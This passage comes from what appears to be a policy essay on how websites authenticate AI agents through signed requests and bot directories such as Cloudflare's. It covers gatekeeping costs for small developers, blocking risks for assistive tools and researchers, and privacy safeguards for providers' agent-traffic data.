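*Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) supports signed requests but criticises how Cloudflare introduced them. To become a "verified bot" or "signed agent", an operator had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare removed agents from its list if their traffic stopped and restored them when it returned. Nemethi describes this as quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for everyone else, because new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. He calls for a directory that no single network controls.

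In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after accusing it of disguising its crawlers to get around sites' instructions. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused visits made at users' request with crawling, and had attributed another company's traffic to Perplexity. Even if Cloudflare was right, it both made the accusation and imposed the penalty.

The signing protocol does not give Cloudflare this role. As Meunier and Major explain, a site can check signatures itself or have a company in front of it do so, and the site decides how to treat the results. Shopify already lets operators request higher limits without registering with Cloudflare. But many site owners may want someone to vet agents for them, since they pay Cloudflare partly to make decisions they lack the time or expertise to make.

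The protocol in Meunier and Major's draft is open to everyone, but it provides no way for sites to share information about whether an agent behaves well. A new operator must therefore earn trust one site at a time or get approval from a network that covers many sites. This lets a large network offer operators a shortcut that few others can match.

### What signing costs a small developer

The technical cost of signing is low, and much less than the cost of a dedicated block of IP addresses, so signatures could help small developers compete with companies that already own such a block.

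Getting sites to recognise an agent's signature may be difficult. For example, a network might list only agents that send at least 10,000 requests a day to the sites it protects. A specialist agent with 200 daily users, each making ten requests, would send only 2,000 and could not qualify, however well it behaved. If a network removes inactive agents, an agent that helps people with their annual tax returns might lose its listing every year. The developer could use a hosted browser that is already listed, but would then depend on the browser's provider and share its reputation.

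Meunier and Major's draft makes signing voluntary for operators, but it allows a site to refuse an unsigned request with a 403 error and ask for a signature. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so a site that refused every unsigned request would lose most of its human visitors. A site is more likely to require signatures only from visitors that look automated. Shopify similarly sets stricter limits for unsigned bots.

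This puts people who use unusual software at risk of being blocked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the other groups warned that website owners could forbid screen readers and password managers if they could use anti-hacking law against tools they dislike. A site that requires signatures could also block these tools by mistaking them for bots.

Researchers may also need to avoid identifying themselves. One study used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted. ProPublica used software to simulate an Amazon shopper and found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. If a site could recognise the researchers' software, it could block them or show them different results. An exception for research would help only if the site could not tell which visits the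 exception covered.

### Remedies

A provider must see its customers' traffic to monitor its agents' combined effects, so it has to control who inside the company can use the results. One option is to separate safety staff, who could see which deployer's agents were overloading a venue, from product staff, who would receive only statistics that combined many customers.

The separation would have to cover software too, since Amazon's retail systems could use sellers' data without a person passing it on. It would also be imperfect, because employees change teams and senior managers may oversee both sides. The provider could log every search for a named customer's usage, as Anthropic logs its reviewers' access to retained conversations.

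A contract could allow the provider to use traffic data for billing, capacity, security and safety, but not to plan a competing product. A deployer would struggle to discover a breach on its own, so the contract could also require an outside audit. Like the trustee in Amazon's case, the auditor could compare access records with product plans and check whether staff had looked up a customer shortly before copying one of its features.

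Combining customers' data does not always hide them. If one deployer produces 90% of the traffic in a category, a total for the category reveals roughly how large that deployer is. Privacy protections designed for individuals do not solve this problem. The budget of 0.04 in Google's study of Gemini applied to one conversation. For a deployer with 5,000 sessions, the combined budget would be

5,000 × 0.04 = 200

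which is so loose that it offers no meaningful protection. To hide the presence of all 5,000 sessions with a budget of 1, the provider would have to add noise averaging about 5,000 sessions. That would be only 2.5% of the venue example's 200,000 sessions, but it would make the count for a category of 3,000 useless.

Sharing counts between providers creates a similar problem. A neutral organisation could add up the messages that different providers' agents send to each venue and publish only the total. But if there were just two providers, each could subtract its own count from the total to find its competitor's. Telling the providers only whether the venue had reached its limit would be safer.

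Open registries, like those Guerreiro and colleagues propose, could reduce any one network's power over agents' access. These registries would be fairer to newcomers if they published their entry rules, required no minimum traffic and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. Sites could still give newly listed agents low rate limits to guard against spammers.

Stricter confidentiality would also keep useful information from the public. No provider appears to publish how many messages its agents send to different kinds of business, so venue owners and regulators cannot easily tell whether agents are causing a general problem. Providers could publish broad totals after a delay of several months, when the figures would be less useful to competitors. A venue with a full inbox would need its own figures the same day, which the provider could share privately.
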